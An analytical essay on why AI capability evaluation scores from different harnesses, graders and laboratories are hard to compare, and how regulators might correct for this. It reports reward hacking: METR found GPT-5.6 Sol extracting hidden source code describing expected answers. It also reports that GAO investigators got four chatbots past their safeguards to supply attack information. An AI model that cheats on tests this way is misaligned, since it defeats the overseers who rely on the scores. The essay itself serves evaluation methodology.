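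OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the likely cause in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products, and Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

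OpenAI concludes that model comparisons should use the settings developers use in their products, because these best match real use. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators, published in May, also treats a model's capabilities as dependent on the harness. ARC Prize thinks a minimal harness that is the same for everyone gives a fairer comparison, and that a truly general AI should cope with it. It now reports scores from both setups.

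In a test of dangerous capabilities, a common harness can favour some models over others, because a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness discards it. Using each developer's own settings avoids this but leaves the choice to the developer. OpenAI wanted a high score on ARC-AGI-3, but B wants a low score on its biology test, so it has no reason to look for the two settings that would triple that score. Attackers will use whatever harness works best, so an authority assessing how dangerous B's model is should give more weight to the higher score. To compare B with A, it needs both models tested the same way.

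Scores can spread quickly without the name of the harness that produced them. TNW reports that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW admits that its own coverage made this mistake. In the Standard harness, where Sol scored 7.8%, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

### When governments tested the same model

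Developers could have commercial reasons for choosing different methods, but government testers who were trying to agree have also got different results. Bodies from nine countries and the EU make up the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In late 2024, its American, British and Singaporean members all tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, whose weights are public.

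Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the American, British and Singaporean institutes got scores more than five points apart when they tested a model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean institutes had used the same examples. They found the cause only after they shared their code and read the transcripts together. They had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning, and their software extracted the final answers differently. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

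On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately prompted the model in different ways. The British institute gave it basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3. The Singaporean institute added four examples, and it scored 77.5. The American institute asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent time refining detailed instructions, and it scored 82.7. If this had been a test of dangerous knowledge with a threshold of 80, only the American institute, which put the most effort into its prompts, would have found the model above the threshold.

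A second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third tested agents, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran its cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

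The testers gave two open models ten attempts at each of 79 hacking puzzles from a set called Intercode and 40 harder ones from Cybench. They then changed one setting at a time, and most changes made little difference. Different prompts had no significant effect. When the testers doubled the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), the models solved almost no more puzzles. When they removed the tool for running Python code, the models usually found another way to run it, although they used far more tokens. A small difference between A's harness and B's therefore won't always spoil a comparison.

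The exception was temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. One model's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures, while the other's hardly changed. At a temperature of 1.0, the sensitive model was about 11 points ahead, so temperature could well have decided which model scored higher. Seah and colleagues think the steadier model was less affected because its other settings already limited randomness. If so, the two models' answers weren't equally random at the same temperature.

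Faults in the test environment can also affect models unequally. Two models were tested on Intercode in the same environment, but its faults may have hindered one more than the other. A keyword search found signs of faults, including missing files and failed connections, in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. One puzzle gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A more capable model would probably have found a way round most of the faults.

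The exercise also shows how much a score can depend on the number of attempts. One model solved 49% of the Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so on 57%. Developers can score such mixed results in different ways. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and otherwise gives a variety of wrong answers. Averaged over many attempts, it gets 0.4 of a mark. If one success in four attempts is enough, it has an 87% chance of full marks. If the developer scores the most frequent answer in 32 attempts, as OpenAI does on its test of biological-risk knowledge, the model will usually get full marks. The blogger Simon Willison quotes a score of 99.2% "within four attempts" for GPT-6 Astra on a reverse-engineering test, which is not comparable with another model's score from a single attempt.

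The network couldn't strictly compare the results of its own exercises. In the third exercise, the safest combinations of model and risk passed about 60% to 70% of the tasks, compared with about 99% in the second. Seah and colleagues think the drop may mean that agents are harder to keep safe, but the models, subjects and amounts of data had also changed.

### Graders, refusals and cheating

Even identical answers can receive different scores. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network's guidance on comparability covers how testers generate a model's output and how they analyse it, including the scoring criteria.

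In another part of the third exercise, people and two AI models graded the same records of agents handling fraud and private information. Depending on the language, one AI grader disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of the tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The AI graders were usually more lenient. For instance, some agents started on a malicious request, then stopped to ask a question. The human graders failed them for starting, while some AI graders passed them because they hadn't finished.

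Suppose developers A and B use graders that disagree on 30 of 200 answers (15%). If the disagreements go both ways, they may largely cancel out. If the same grader is more lenient every time they disagree, its developer's score will be 15 percentage points higher for the same answers. Graders should disagree much less about short factual answers than about an agent's conduct.

How to count refusals is another choice, and it moved GPT-Rosalind-6's score on one biology test by almost seven points.

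Different ways of scoring cheating have produced the largest measured difference of this kind. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. For example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's usual rule counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data left. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

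The interval under METR's usual scoring rule excludes both of the other estimates. It accounts for sampling error under that rule but not for the choice of rule, just as B's margin doesn't account for the harness. The wording of the instructions may also matter, because METR believes it can influence how often a model cheats.

The scoring rule also affects how Sol compares with other models. At 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6. Neither rule is obviously correct for a safety test. A model that finds the answer in hidden files may be unable to do the task itself, but it is good at getting past restrictions, which an authority would also want to know.

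### Human baselines and thresholds

Two developers could get the same scores and still make different claims about danger, because those claims depend on what the scores are compared with. Developers often compare them with the performance of human experts. Reed and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no expert scores for its chemical and biological tests. When they added expert scores from other sources, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. Even that comparison was uneven, because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test and Gemini had taken the easier one.

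ARC-AGI-3 has two human baselines, which measure different things. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which is about whether people can finish them. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, which is about how efficiently that tester played. Sol's score of 38.3% in OpenAI's harness looks poor compared with 100% but respectable compared with 48%.

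The other choice is the threshold, and when developers set their own, the same score can lead to opposite decisions. Reed and colleagues also found that none of the three reports they examined, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, stated concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusion. When two developers both say that a model lacks a dangerous capability, readers may be unable to tell whether they mean the same thing.

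### Same score, same ranking, same side of the line

How closely A and B need to match their methods depends on what the authority wants to conclude. The least demanding claim is that two testers who give one model the same test will get the same score. On GSM8K, the three institutes came within 1.6 points of each other after they fixed their code. To support this claim, testers only need to copy each other's settings, even if the settings are bad.

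Showing that A's model is more capable than B's requires more evidence. A harness that lowers both scores by the same amount doesn't change the ranking, but the effects are often unequal, as they were for temperature in the joint exercise and for cheating in METR's test. The authority has to show either that the conditions affected both models equally or that the gap is too large for the conditions to explain.

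In spring 2026, investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok by trying to obtain information that would help with an attack. They tested each platform once, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Two platforms got a scenario about a bomb and the other two got one about the electrical grid. Each platform supplied usable information in less than 12 hours. MeriTalk (2026) reports that the GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured one point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and did not support comparisons between platforms.

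If one platform's safeguards had failed sooner than another's, one trial each would not be enough to tell whether the cause was the platform, the scenario or the investigators' luck. The results also don't necessarily apply to later models. OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses using GPT-6 Astra and said that it generally refused more of them, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), though nobody independent had checked this. The study can still show that the safeguards of every platform tested can fail, since that takes only one success and the investigators got past them all.

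Showing that a model is on the right side of a threshold is usually harder than ranking it, because the score itself has to be accurate as well as the order. Suppose models that score above 60% need strong safeguards, and developers A and B both use a harness that lowers every model's score by ten points. With a better harness, A's model would score 72% and B's 64%, but the developers report 62% and 54%. They would get the same score for the same model, and they rank the two models correctly, but B releases its model with weak safeguards when it should have strong ones.

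This can be easier when a model is far from the threshold. METR didn't consider any of its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol robust, yet it concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. This is reasonable when a model is so far below a threshold that even a large measurement error wouldn't matter. B's model is too close for that, because it is only six points below its threshold, and on SQuAD2.0 the British and American scores for a single model differed by more than nine points.

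## What would make results comparable

An authority has several ways to check whether the difference between A's 62% and B's 54% comes from the models or the harnesses. The weakest is to require both developers to report how they tested. The authority could also require them to test in the same way, have both test the same third model for comparison, or compare their laboratories regularly.

### Reporting the same details

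STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, has 28 criteria under six headings: the threat, how the test is built and graded, elicitation, performance, the baseline for comparison, and how the results are interpreted. Besides basic facts such as the number of questions, McCaslin and colleagues want a developer to publish an example question, state how often human graders agreed, give results under alternative test conditions, and record notable disagreements over what the results mean. A developer can leave out details that might help an attacker if it shows those details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishes that body's statement instead.

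The results under alternative conditions would help most in comparing A with B. If A reports that its model's score drops from 62% to 52% when the model can't check its own work, readers can see that the self-checking allowed by A's harness could account for the whole gap between A and B.

Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before the standard. Some of its 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, which is presumably why the counts are out of 23. Sixteen criteria were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of those were met fully. No report met any of the other seven, even partly.

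Those figures pool the best of all three reports, and each report did much worse alone. For any one test, the Opus 4 report fully or partly met at most 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. The developers also left out different things. All three ran a version of SecureBio's virology test, but Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals without expert scores and OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse, so each could have filled its gap by reporting what the others did.

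The seven criteria that nobody met include a full account of elicitation, which readers need most when comparing two scores. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may withhold it because it could help attackers or has commercial value. The reports date from spring 2025, and reporting may have improved since.

STREAM mostly covers the test itself. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose that reports also state who the evaluators were, what access and time they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. They scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, giving 0 for no information on a topic, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. The average score was 0.86. Reports did best on limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluation covered (1.25), and worst on access and resources (0.35) and on the selection and payment of evaluators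 (0.15).

The length of access matters for comparison because an evaluator with four days will probably get less out of a model than one with twenty. If A's evaluators had a month and B's had a week, some of the eight points could be due to the extra time.

### What 101,843 results leave out

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected 101,843 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Its system attaches four signals to a result: whether the published settings are enough to repeat the test, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different setups or organisations diverge.

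Reports omitted at least one basic setting for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. They omitted the limit on output length for 95.6% and the temperature for 93.9%. Both settings have changed scores in the joint exercises that government institutes ran. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For these pairs, the outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers gave none.

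For 98.2% of the pairs, only a single party had reported a result, so readers usually have nothing to check a score against. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. That share may overstate how often a second tester would disagree, since people may be more likely to repeat a test whose result looks odd. The threshold also ignores sampling error. The collection consists mainly of public benchmarks, so the figures are only indirect evidence about developers' private tests of dangerous capabilities.

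A reader can compare many results only if they share a format. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) found 31 formats in use and introduced a single one to replace them. Its software converts results from three popular evaluation frameworks. Each record states who ran the test, which model they used, how they accessed it, what settings they chose and what the score means. A tester can attach a second file with the model's answer to every question.

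This second file would let an authority do the paired calculation that system cards don't allow. The calculation doesn't need the text of the questions, which developers could reasonably refuse to share if the questions are about weapons. If A and B used the same questions, each could submit a list of question numbers marked right or wrong.

A common format can also show where two sets of results differ. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen public tests and compared their results with the official ones, question by question. On one test, the two runs had followed the same procedure but used different examples because the software had ordered the data rows differently. On another, the official record for one family of models contained empty answers, all scored as zero, while the rerun produced actual answers that earned a few points. Neither fault would have been visible from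 the total scores. However, the format can't always reveal the cause of a difference, because a tester may not have recorded how the model was served.

### What to disclose, and to whom

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI safety institute, recommends that evaluators be transparent by default. At a minimum, they should state the test's purpose and method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result, and any conflict of interest. They should withhold datasets with dangerous content, working jailbreaks, and enough of the test questions to prevent developers from training on them.

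The post distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes get sensitive details under controls, and the developer gets the full findings so that it can fix the model. As a trusted body, a central authority could compare A's and B's elicitation closely without either company publishing it.

The institute also wants almost every score to have a confidence interval. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74% to 89%. Another model's score of 87 may not be evidence that it is better, because the two intervals overlap. Overlap is a useful warning but a rough test. A's and B's intervals also overlap, though a paired comparison on shared questions might still show that one is better.

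The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that evaluators save full logs of the model's answers and of any AI grader's decisions, along with the model version, the company serving the model, the exact code version, and every relevant setting. It also recommends labeling each run so that nobody later mistakes a debugging run for the final one.

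Even full disclosure would not be enough for the authority to compare results. Suppose A and B publish everything, and readers learn that A allowed 50 steps per question and B allowed 20, that they used different graders, and that B's prompt was shorter. Readers then know three reasons why the scores might differ, but not how many points each accounts for. The joint exercise on agents showed that this is hard to guess, because temperature mattered far more than the budget. Someone has to run the models again under matched conditions. The disclosures can be used to decide which conditions to match, and sometimes to see that the results can't be made comparable.

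### The same harness or each developer's best effort

The authority could require A and B to use one harness, with the same prompts, tools, budget and grader. Differences in the two teams' engineering would then no longer affect how their scores compare.

Telling A and B to use MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, would not make their scores comparable if they ran it with different harnesses. Testers once reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for Meta's LLaMA 65B model on MMLU. Batzner and colleagues cite the explanation that the testers had used different harnesses for nominally the same test.

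But as the dispute over ARC-AGI-3 showed, a common harness may not elicit every model's best performance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science partly resolves this conflict by treating grading separately from how answers are produced. Grading should be the same whatever the purpose of the test. Whether prompts and settings should also be the same depends on what the evaluator wants to learn.

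Common grading is the easiest improvement to make here. The authority could grade both developers' saved answers with one carefully checked grader, without running either model. If developer A's grader had been more lenient on 15% of the answers, regrading would remove that difference.

For the production of answers, an authority could ask for two scores, one from a standard harness and one from the developer's best effort. Suppose the results are these:

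| Model | Standard harness | Developer's best effort | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 58% | 62% | 62% |
| B's | 61% | 54% | 61% |

The standard harness is the fairer basis for ranking the models, and it puts B's model three points ahead, well within the margin of error. For the 60% line, each model's higher score matters more, and by that score both models need stronger safeguards. B's supposed best effort scored seven points lower than the standard harness, which nobody had adapted to its model. Bad luck or a fault in B's code may explain the gap, but the authority would have good reason to look at how hard B had tried.

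An evaluator making a best effort might try twenty prompts and report the best score on the same questions, which would overstate what the model can do because some of the improvement is luck. The network therefore advises tuning the prompts on one set of questions and reporting the score on another. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final score. If B kept 50 of its 200 questions for the final score, the margin of error on its 54% would grow from about 7 points to 14. A larger pool of questions would reduce that margin, but the authority would have to pay someone to write them.

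The authority can also give both models the same number of tokens, the same number of attempts or the same budget, but usually not all three, so conditions that are equal in one respect may differ in another. Batzner and colleagues describe a test on which two agent harnesses running the same model were equally accurate, but one was cheaper and faster. An authority worried about amateurs with small budgets might set a spending limit, while one worried about governments might let the models run until their scores stopped rising.

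Standard harnesses also need updating, and after each update new scores can't be compared directly with older ones. The authority can restore the comparison by running a few older models on both versions. Updates can't be avoided yet because methods aren't settled. NIST, the American standards institute, describes its recommended practices for automated benchmark tests as preliminary, and the network's guidance omits tests of safeguards and covers agents only to a limited extent.

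### A reference model

Sometimes a developer can't use a common harness, perhaps because its unreleased model runs only on its own internal software. The authority could then give laboratories A and B the same fixed reference model to test in their own harnesses alongside their own models.

Suppose A's laboratory scores the reference model at 50% and B's laboratory scores it at 42%. Both tested the same model, so the eight-point difference comes from the laboratories or from chance. A's own model scored 62% and B's scored 54%. Each is 12 points above the reference model's score in the same laboratory, so there is no gap between the two developers' models when they are measured against the reference model.

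The correction works by subtraction. Let *a*, *b* and *r* be the scores that A's model, B's model and the reference model would get in a neutral harness, and let *h*ᴬ and *h*ᴮ be the points that A's and B's methods add.

- A's laboratory reports *a* + *h*ᴬ for its own model and *r* + *h*ᴬ for the reference model, a difference of *a* − *r*.
- B's laboratory reports *b* + *h*ᴮ and *r* + *h*ᴮ, a difference of *b* − *r*.

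The authority wants to know *a* − *b*, which it can get by subtracting one difference from the other, without measuring *h*ᴬ or *h*ᴮ.

This correction assumes that a harness adds the same number of points to every model. The reference model scored eight points higher in A's harness than in B's. If A's engineers built their harness around their own model, that model might score 14 points higher in A's harness than in B's. It would then have scored only 48% in B's harness, six points below B's model. If the difference were only two points, A's model would have scored 60% in B's harness, six points above B's model. The corrected gap would be zero in both cases.

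There is good evidence that the assumption can fail. Batzner and colleagues compared two agent harnesses on a test called CORE-Bench Hard, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. Switching from one harness to the other raised one model's accuracy substantially and lowered the other's. Since this happened with two models from the same developer, a reference model from a different company would be a poor guide to them. The assumption may well hold better for tests with short factual answers, because the harness does less in those tests.

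An authority could check the assumption by using several reference models of different makes and strengths. If A's laboratory scores them 7, 8 and 9 points higher than B's, the authority can subtract eight points from A's results with some confidence. If the differences are 2, 8 and 15 points, no single correction will work, and the authority would have to go back to a common harness.

Subtraction also works poorly near the ends of the scale, because a harness can't add eight points to a score of 97%. Statisticians often use odds instead, which are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The odds for A's model are 1.63 times those for the reference model and the odds for B's are 1.62 times, so the conclusion hardly changes. But if A's model had scored 92%, subtracting eight points would put it at 84% in B's harness, while the odds method would put it at 89%. Neither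 estimate is certain to be right. NIST's *New Report*, an announcement about statistical models for AI tests, warns that common ways of analysing benchmarks can rest on implicit assumptions, and subtraction is an example.

### What the correction costs

The corrected gap has four scores in it instead of two, and each brings its own sampling error. If all four samples of 200 questions are independent, the standard error is

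√[(0.62 × 0.38 + 0.54 × 0.46 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.42 × 0.58) / 200],

or about 7.0 percentage points. The 95% margin grows from about 9.6 points to 13.7. The authority's best estimate is now that the models are equal, but either could be nearly 14 points ahead. It has replaced a precise answer that might be biased with a less precise one that is probably less biased.

The margin shrinks if each laboratory gives the reference model the same questions as its own model. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5 in each laboratory, the margin drops to about 9.7 points, so the corrected comparison would be almost as precise as the original comparison of independent samples.

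The reference model can also help show whether a developer's model crosses the threshold, provided the authority has tested the reference model thoroughly. Suppose the reference model scores 55% with the authority's best harness. Both developers' models scored 12 points higher than the reference model, which suggests that both would score about 67% with the authority's methods. B's model, which seemed safely below the 60% threshold, is then probably above it. This estimate has a margin of error of about ten points even if the authority's 55% is exact, so B could reasonably ask for a direct test before accepting the result.

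B could also cheat in a new way, by putting less effort into prompting its own model than the reference model so that its own looks only slightly more capable. The authority would need records showing that B's staff spent similar effort on both.

Finally, the reference model has to stay fixed. A commercial model accessed over the internet is unsuitable because its provider can change it without changing its name. The authority should choose a model with public weights and distribute a hash of them and instructions for running it. It would need to replace the model occasionally, since one that gets nearly everything wrong on the latest tests would be little use for testing a harness. Running the old and new reference models side by side for a while would make it possible to relate results from before and after the change.

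### Scoring the laboratories

An authority can also use a shared model to judge the laboratories themselves. In a proficiency test, an organiser sends the same item to many laboratories and scores each on how close it comes to an assigned value. Accredited laboratories already have to compare their results with others' where suitable exercises exist. ISO 13528, the international standard on the statistics of these exercises, gives several ways to score them. The simplest is the *z*-score:

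*z* = (*x* − *X*) / *σ*

Here *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the assigned value, and *σ* is a standard deviation that the organiser chooses to reflect how much disagreement is tolerable. A *z* between −2 and 2 is acceptable. An absolute value between 2 and 3 is a warning, and one of 3 or more calls for action.

The other common score takes account of how precise each result claims to be:

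*E*ₙ = (*x* − *X*) / √(*U*ₓ² + *U*ᵪ²)

*U*ₓ is the expanded uncertainty of the laboratory's result, usually twice its standard uncertainty, and *U*ᵪ is that of the assigned value. An *E*ₙ between −1 and 1 means the laboratory's result and the assigned value agree within their stated uncertainties.

Suppose the assigned value for the reference model is 48%, with an expanded uncertainty of 2 points, and the organiser sets *σ* at 4 points. Every laboratory uses the same 200 questions, and a third laboratory, C, gets 36%. As in the earlier example, differences in prompts and grading give each result a standard uncertainty of 2.5 points, so *U*ₓ is 5 points.

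| Laboratory | Score | *z* | *E*ₙ with *U*ₓ = 5 | *E*ₙ with *U*ₓ = 8.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| B | 42% | −1.5 | −1.11 | −0.68 |
| C | 36% | −3.0 | −2.23 | −1.36 |

B passes on its *z*-score but fails on *E*ₙ, because it claims more precision than its result supports. In the last column, the laboratories also include uncertainty from the random draw of questions, which raises *U*ₓ to 8.6. B then passes both. But all the laboratories used the same questions, so the draw can't explain why B's result differs from the assigned value, and the organiser shouldn't let B include that uncertainty.

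Laboratories A and B both have acceptable *z*-scores, although their results for the same model are eight points apart. An authority could truthfully announce that both had passed even if their methods caused the entire original gap. To compare scores that are eight points apart, it needs to use a *σ* much smaller than 4 or combine the proficiency test with the reference-model correction.

The assigned value is harder to set for AI than for chemistry, because nobody can prepare a model with a known score. Organisers often use the participants' consensus instead, which may penalise the best laboratory. On SQuAD2.0, the three government institutes got 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7. The American institute got the highest score, using carefully refined prompts. If an organiser took the middle score as the assigned value and set *σ* at 2.5, the American result would receive a warning with a *z* of about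 2.1, while the British result, from the simplest prompt, would pass at −1.7. An authority would do better to let a few expert laboratories set the value after seriously trying to elicit the model's best performance.

There is no known regular proficiency test for AI evaluators. The network's joint exercises come closest, and the first led the institutes to find faults in their own code, as a proficiency test should. But not every joint exercise compares laboratories. In the multilingual one, Singapore's institute tested both models in all ten languages on its own platform, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Kenya's participants worked on the results but did not repeat the evaluation. The exercise found differences of up to 31 percentage points between the two models in Kiswahili, but it couldn't show whether another laboratory would have found the same.

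### When regulators approved banks' own models

Bank supervisors have tried something similar to certifying A's and B's programmes and then using the scores those programmes produce. A bank must hold capital in proportion to its risk-weighted assets, which count a risky loan more heavily than a safe one. International rules let large banks calculate the risk with their own statistical models once a supervisor has approved the models. The rules have allowed this for trading risks since the 1990s and for loans since the 2000s.

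At a capital requirement of 8%, a bank that assigns a risk weight of 50% to a €100 million loan needs €4 million of capital for it. A bank whose model assigns the same loan a weight of 30% needs €2.4 million.

In 2013, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets the international rules, published the results of a test in which banks used their approved models to assess identical hypothetical portfolios. Because the portfolios were identical, any difference between banks had to come from the models or from how national supervisors applied the rules. For one diversified trading portfolio, the highest capital requirement was roughly two and a half times the lowest.

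The exercise on loans covered 32 large banks. Their models mostly ranked borrowers in the same order of risk but gave different estimates of how risky they were. The Committee calculated that, starting from a capital ratio of 10%, these differences would move the ratio by no more than one percentage point for 22 of the banks, and by about two points up or down for the most extreme. Two banks with the same capital and the same loans could therefore have ratios of 8% and 12%, because one bank's model produced a risk estimate about 50% higher than the other's.

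The banking case is the strongest precedent for doubting that certified programmes will produce comparable scores. The banks had more data, older methods and closer supervision than AI developers do, yet they still used different scales after approval. The case also shows that a hypothetical portfolio, the banking equivalent of a reference model, can expose differences that inspections of each bank had not removed. The banks' agreement on ranking suggests that an authority might be able to trust developers' comparisons of their own models before it can trust a common threshold.

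Some of the variation in the exercise came from supervisors' own choices, and defaults are rare in the loan portfolios it used, so even an honest bank had little evidence to work with. The exercise therefore did not show that banks were cheating. The Committee attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in risk weights on banks' actual loan books to differences in what the banks owned, so the exercise did not show that most of the differences between real banks were spurious either. AI developers may have a worse problem with rare events. Banks eventually see some borrowers default and can check their predictions, but nobody has a record of AI-assisted attacks large enough to check a biology score against.

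In response, the Committee agreed in 2017 to restrict the use of the models for some assets, such as loans to large companies, and to introduce an output floor. The floor, which regulators have been phasing in over several years, prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what a standard formula would give. If the formula gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion, but if the models give €80 billion, the floor has no effect.

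A floor limits how far a favourable model can lower a bank's requirement, but it doesn't make banks comparable, since two banks with the same assets can still be at €75 billion and €95 billion. An AI authority needs that limit most, because a score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. Counting the higher of B's own score and its score in the standard harness is a stricter floor of this kind. Bank regulators left a gap of 27.5% partly so that banks would still gain from measuring risk more accurately. When an AI developer's own test finds less capability than the standard harness did, the developer has usually just tested its model less well, so the authority has little reason to accept the lower score.

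## Whether one jurisdiction's certificate can count in another

B sells its model in several countries, and each could ask for the biology test to be repeated. The alternative is mutual recognition, an agreement in which each country accepts certain findings made under the others' systems.

A country might recognise the raw result (B's model answered 108 of 200 questions correctly under stated conditions), the competence of whoever ran the test, or the final judgement that the model is acceptable to release.

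Countries can accept the same test result and trust the same evaluator while disagreeing about what safeguards the result calls for. Suppose developer B's home country requires stronger safeguards at a score of 60% and another country requires them at 50%. Both can accept that the score is 54% and that B's evaluators are competent. Each country then applies its own threshold, so B releases the model as planned at home and adds safeguards abroad, without anyone repeating the test.

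The separation isn't perfect, because a country's view of the danger affects what it wants to measure. A government that worries about novices doing laboratory work will want a trial with novices and won't accept a quiz score instead, even an accurate one. Countries therefore have to agree that at least some tests are worth running, even if they draw different conclusions from the results.

### Chemical safety studies

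The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has run a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data since 1981. It requires each participating country to accept a chemical safety study from another if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of Good Laboratory Practice.

The guidelines specify the method, and the one for cancer studies in rodents, for example, calls for at least 50 animals of each sex in each dose group. Each country inspects its own laboratories, and inspectors from other countries periodically check how well it does so. A regulator that doubts a foreign study can ask the laboratory's home country to audit it. Governments therefore need to trust only a few dozen inspection programmes instead of every laboratory.

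Each jurisdiction still decides for itself whether to approve a chemical. The EU withdrew approval for the weedkiller atrazine in 2004 because of groundwater contamination, while American farmers still use it. But a manufacturer can submit the same rat study in both places. The OECD estimated in 2019 that the system saves governments and industry more than €300 million a year. Countries outside the OECD can also join, as Singapore has done.

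The duty to accept data covers only methods that have a guideline, and a new guideline usually takes years to write and validate. AI tests go out of date much faster, as SWE-bench Verified did within two years. A guideline for AI would therefore have to specify how to write, run and grade a test, while allowing the questions to change. Countries would then need to show that each new set of questions was as hard as the last.

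### Accreditors who check each other

A laboratory's competence is recognized abroad through accreditors. A national accreditor assesses the laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025, and assessors from other countries' accreditors examine the national accreditor against ISO/IEC 17011. An accreditor that passes joins an arrangement whose members treat one another's accreditations as equivalent to their own, and its peers re-examine it every few years.

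Until the end of 2025, two organisations ran recognition arrangements. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation covered laboratories and inspection bodies, and the International Accreditation Forum covered the accreditation of certifiers, including those that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. They merged into Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, which took over on 1 January 2026, so one organisation now manages recognition for both kinds of certificate a developer might hold.

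The arrangement binds accreditors, not governments, so a regulator can still insist on a local laboratory unless its own law forbids this. If no accreditor has assessed anyone for tests of hazardous biological knowledge, foreign accreditors have nothing to recognise. Once one had, the others could presumably recognise that accreditation under the existing arrangement, without a new treaty, provided they had the expertise to check the assessment.

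### Security products and the limit on depth

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement comes closest to recognising a finished certificate. It covers security evaluations of products such as firewalls and smart cards. The manufacturer states what the product is meant to protect against, a licensed laboratory tests those claims, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. More than 30 countries accept these certificates, though only some issue them.

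The Common Criteria have seven assurance levels, which describe how thoroughly evaluators examine a product, not how secure it is. At level 1, evaluators mostly test functions against the documentation. At level 4, they also examine the detailed design and some of the source code. Level 7 requires a formal, mathematical treatment of the design.

Members used to recognise certificates up to level 4, but in 2014 they lowered the general limit to level 2. Certificates can still be recognised up to level 4 if the product was evaluated against a "collaborative protection profile", a detailed set of requirements and tests that members have agreed for one type of product. Members made this change partly because laboratories in different countries could reproduce each other's results more reliably when they followed a detailed common procedure. Deeper evaluations depend more on the individual evaluator's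 skill.

AI authorities could draw a similar line, accepting foreign scores from question-and-answer tests with an agreed procedure but repeating work that relies on expert judgement, such as an open-ended attempt to break a model's safeguards. But expert work is often more informative about danger, so recognition would apply mainly to the weaker evidence.

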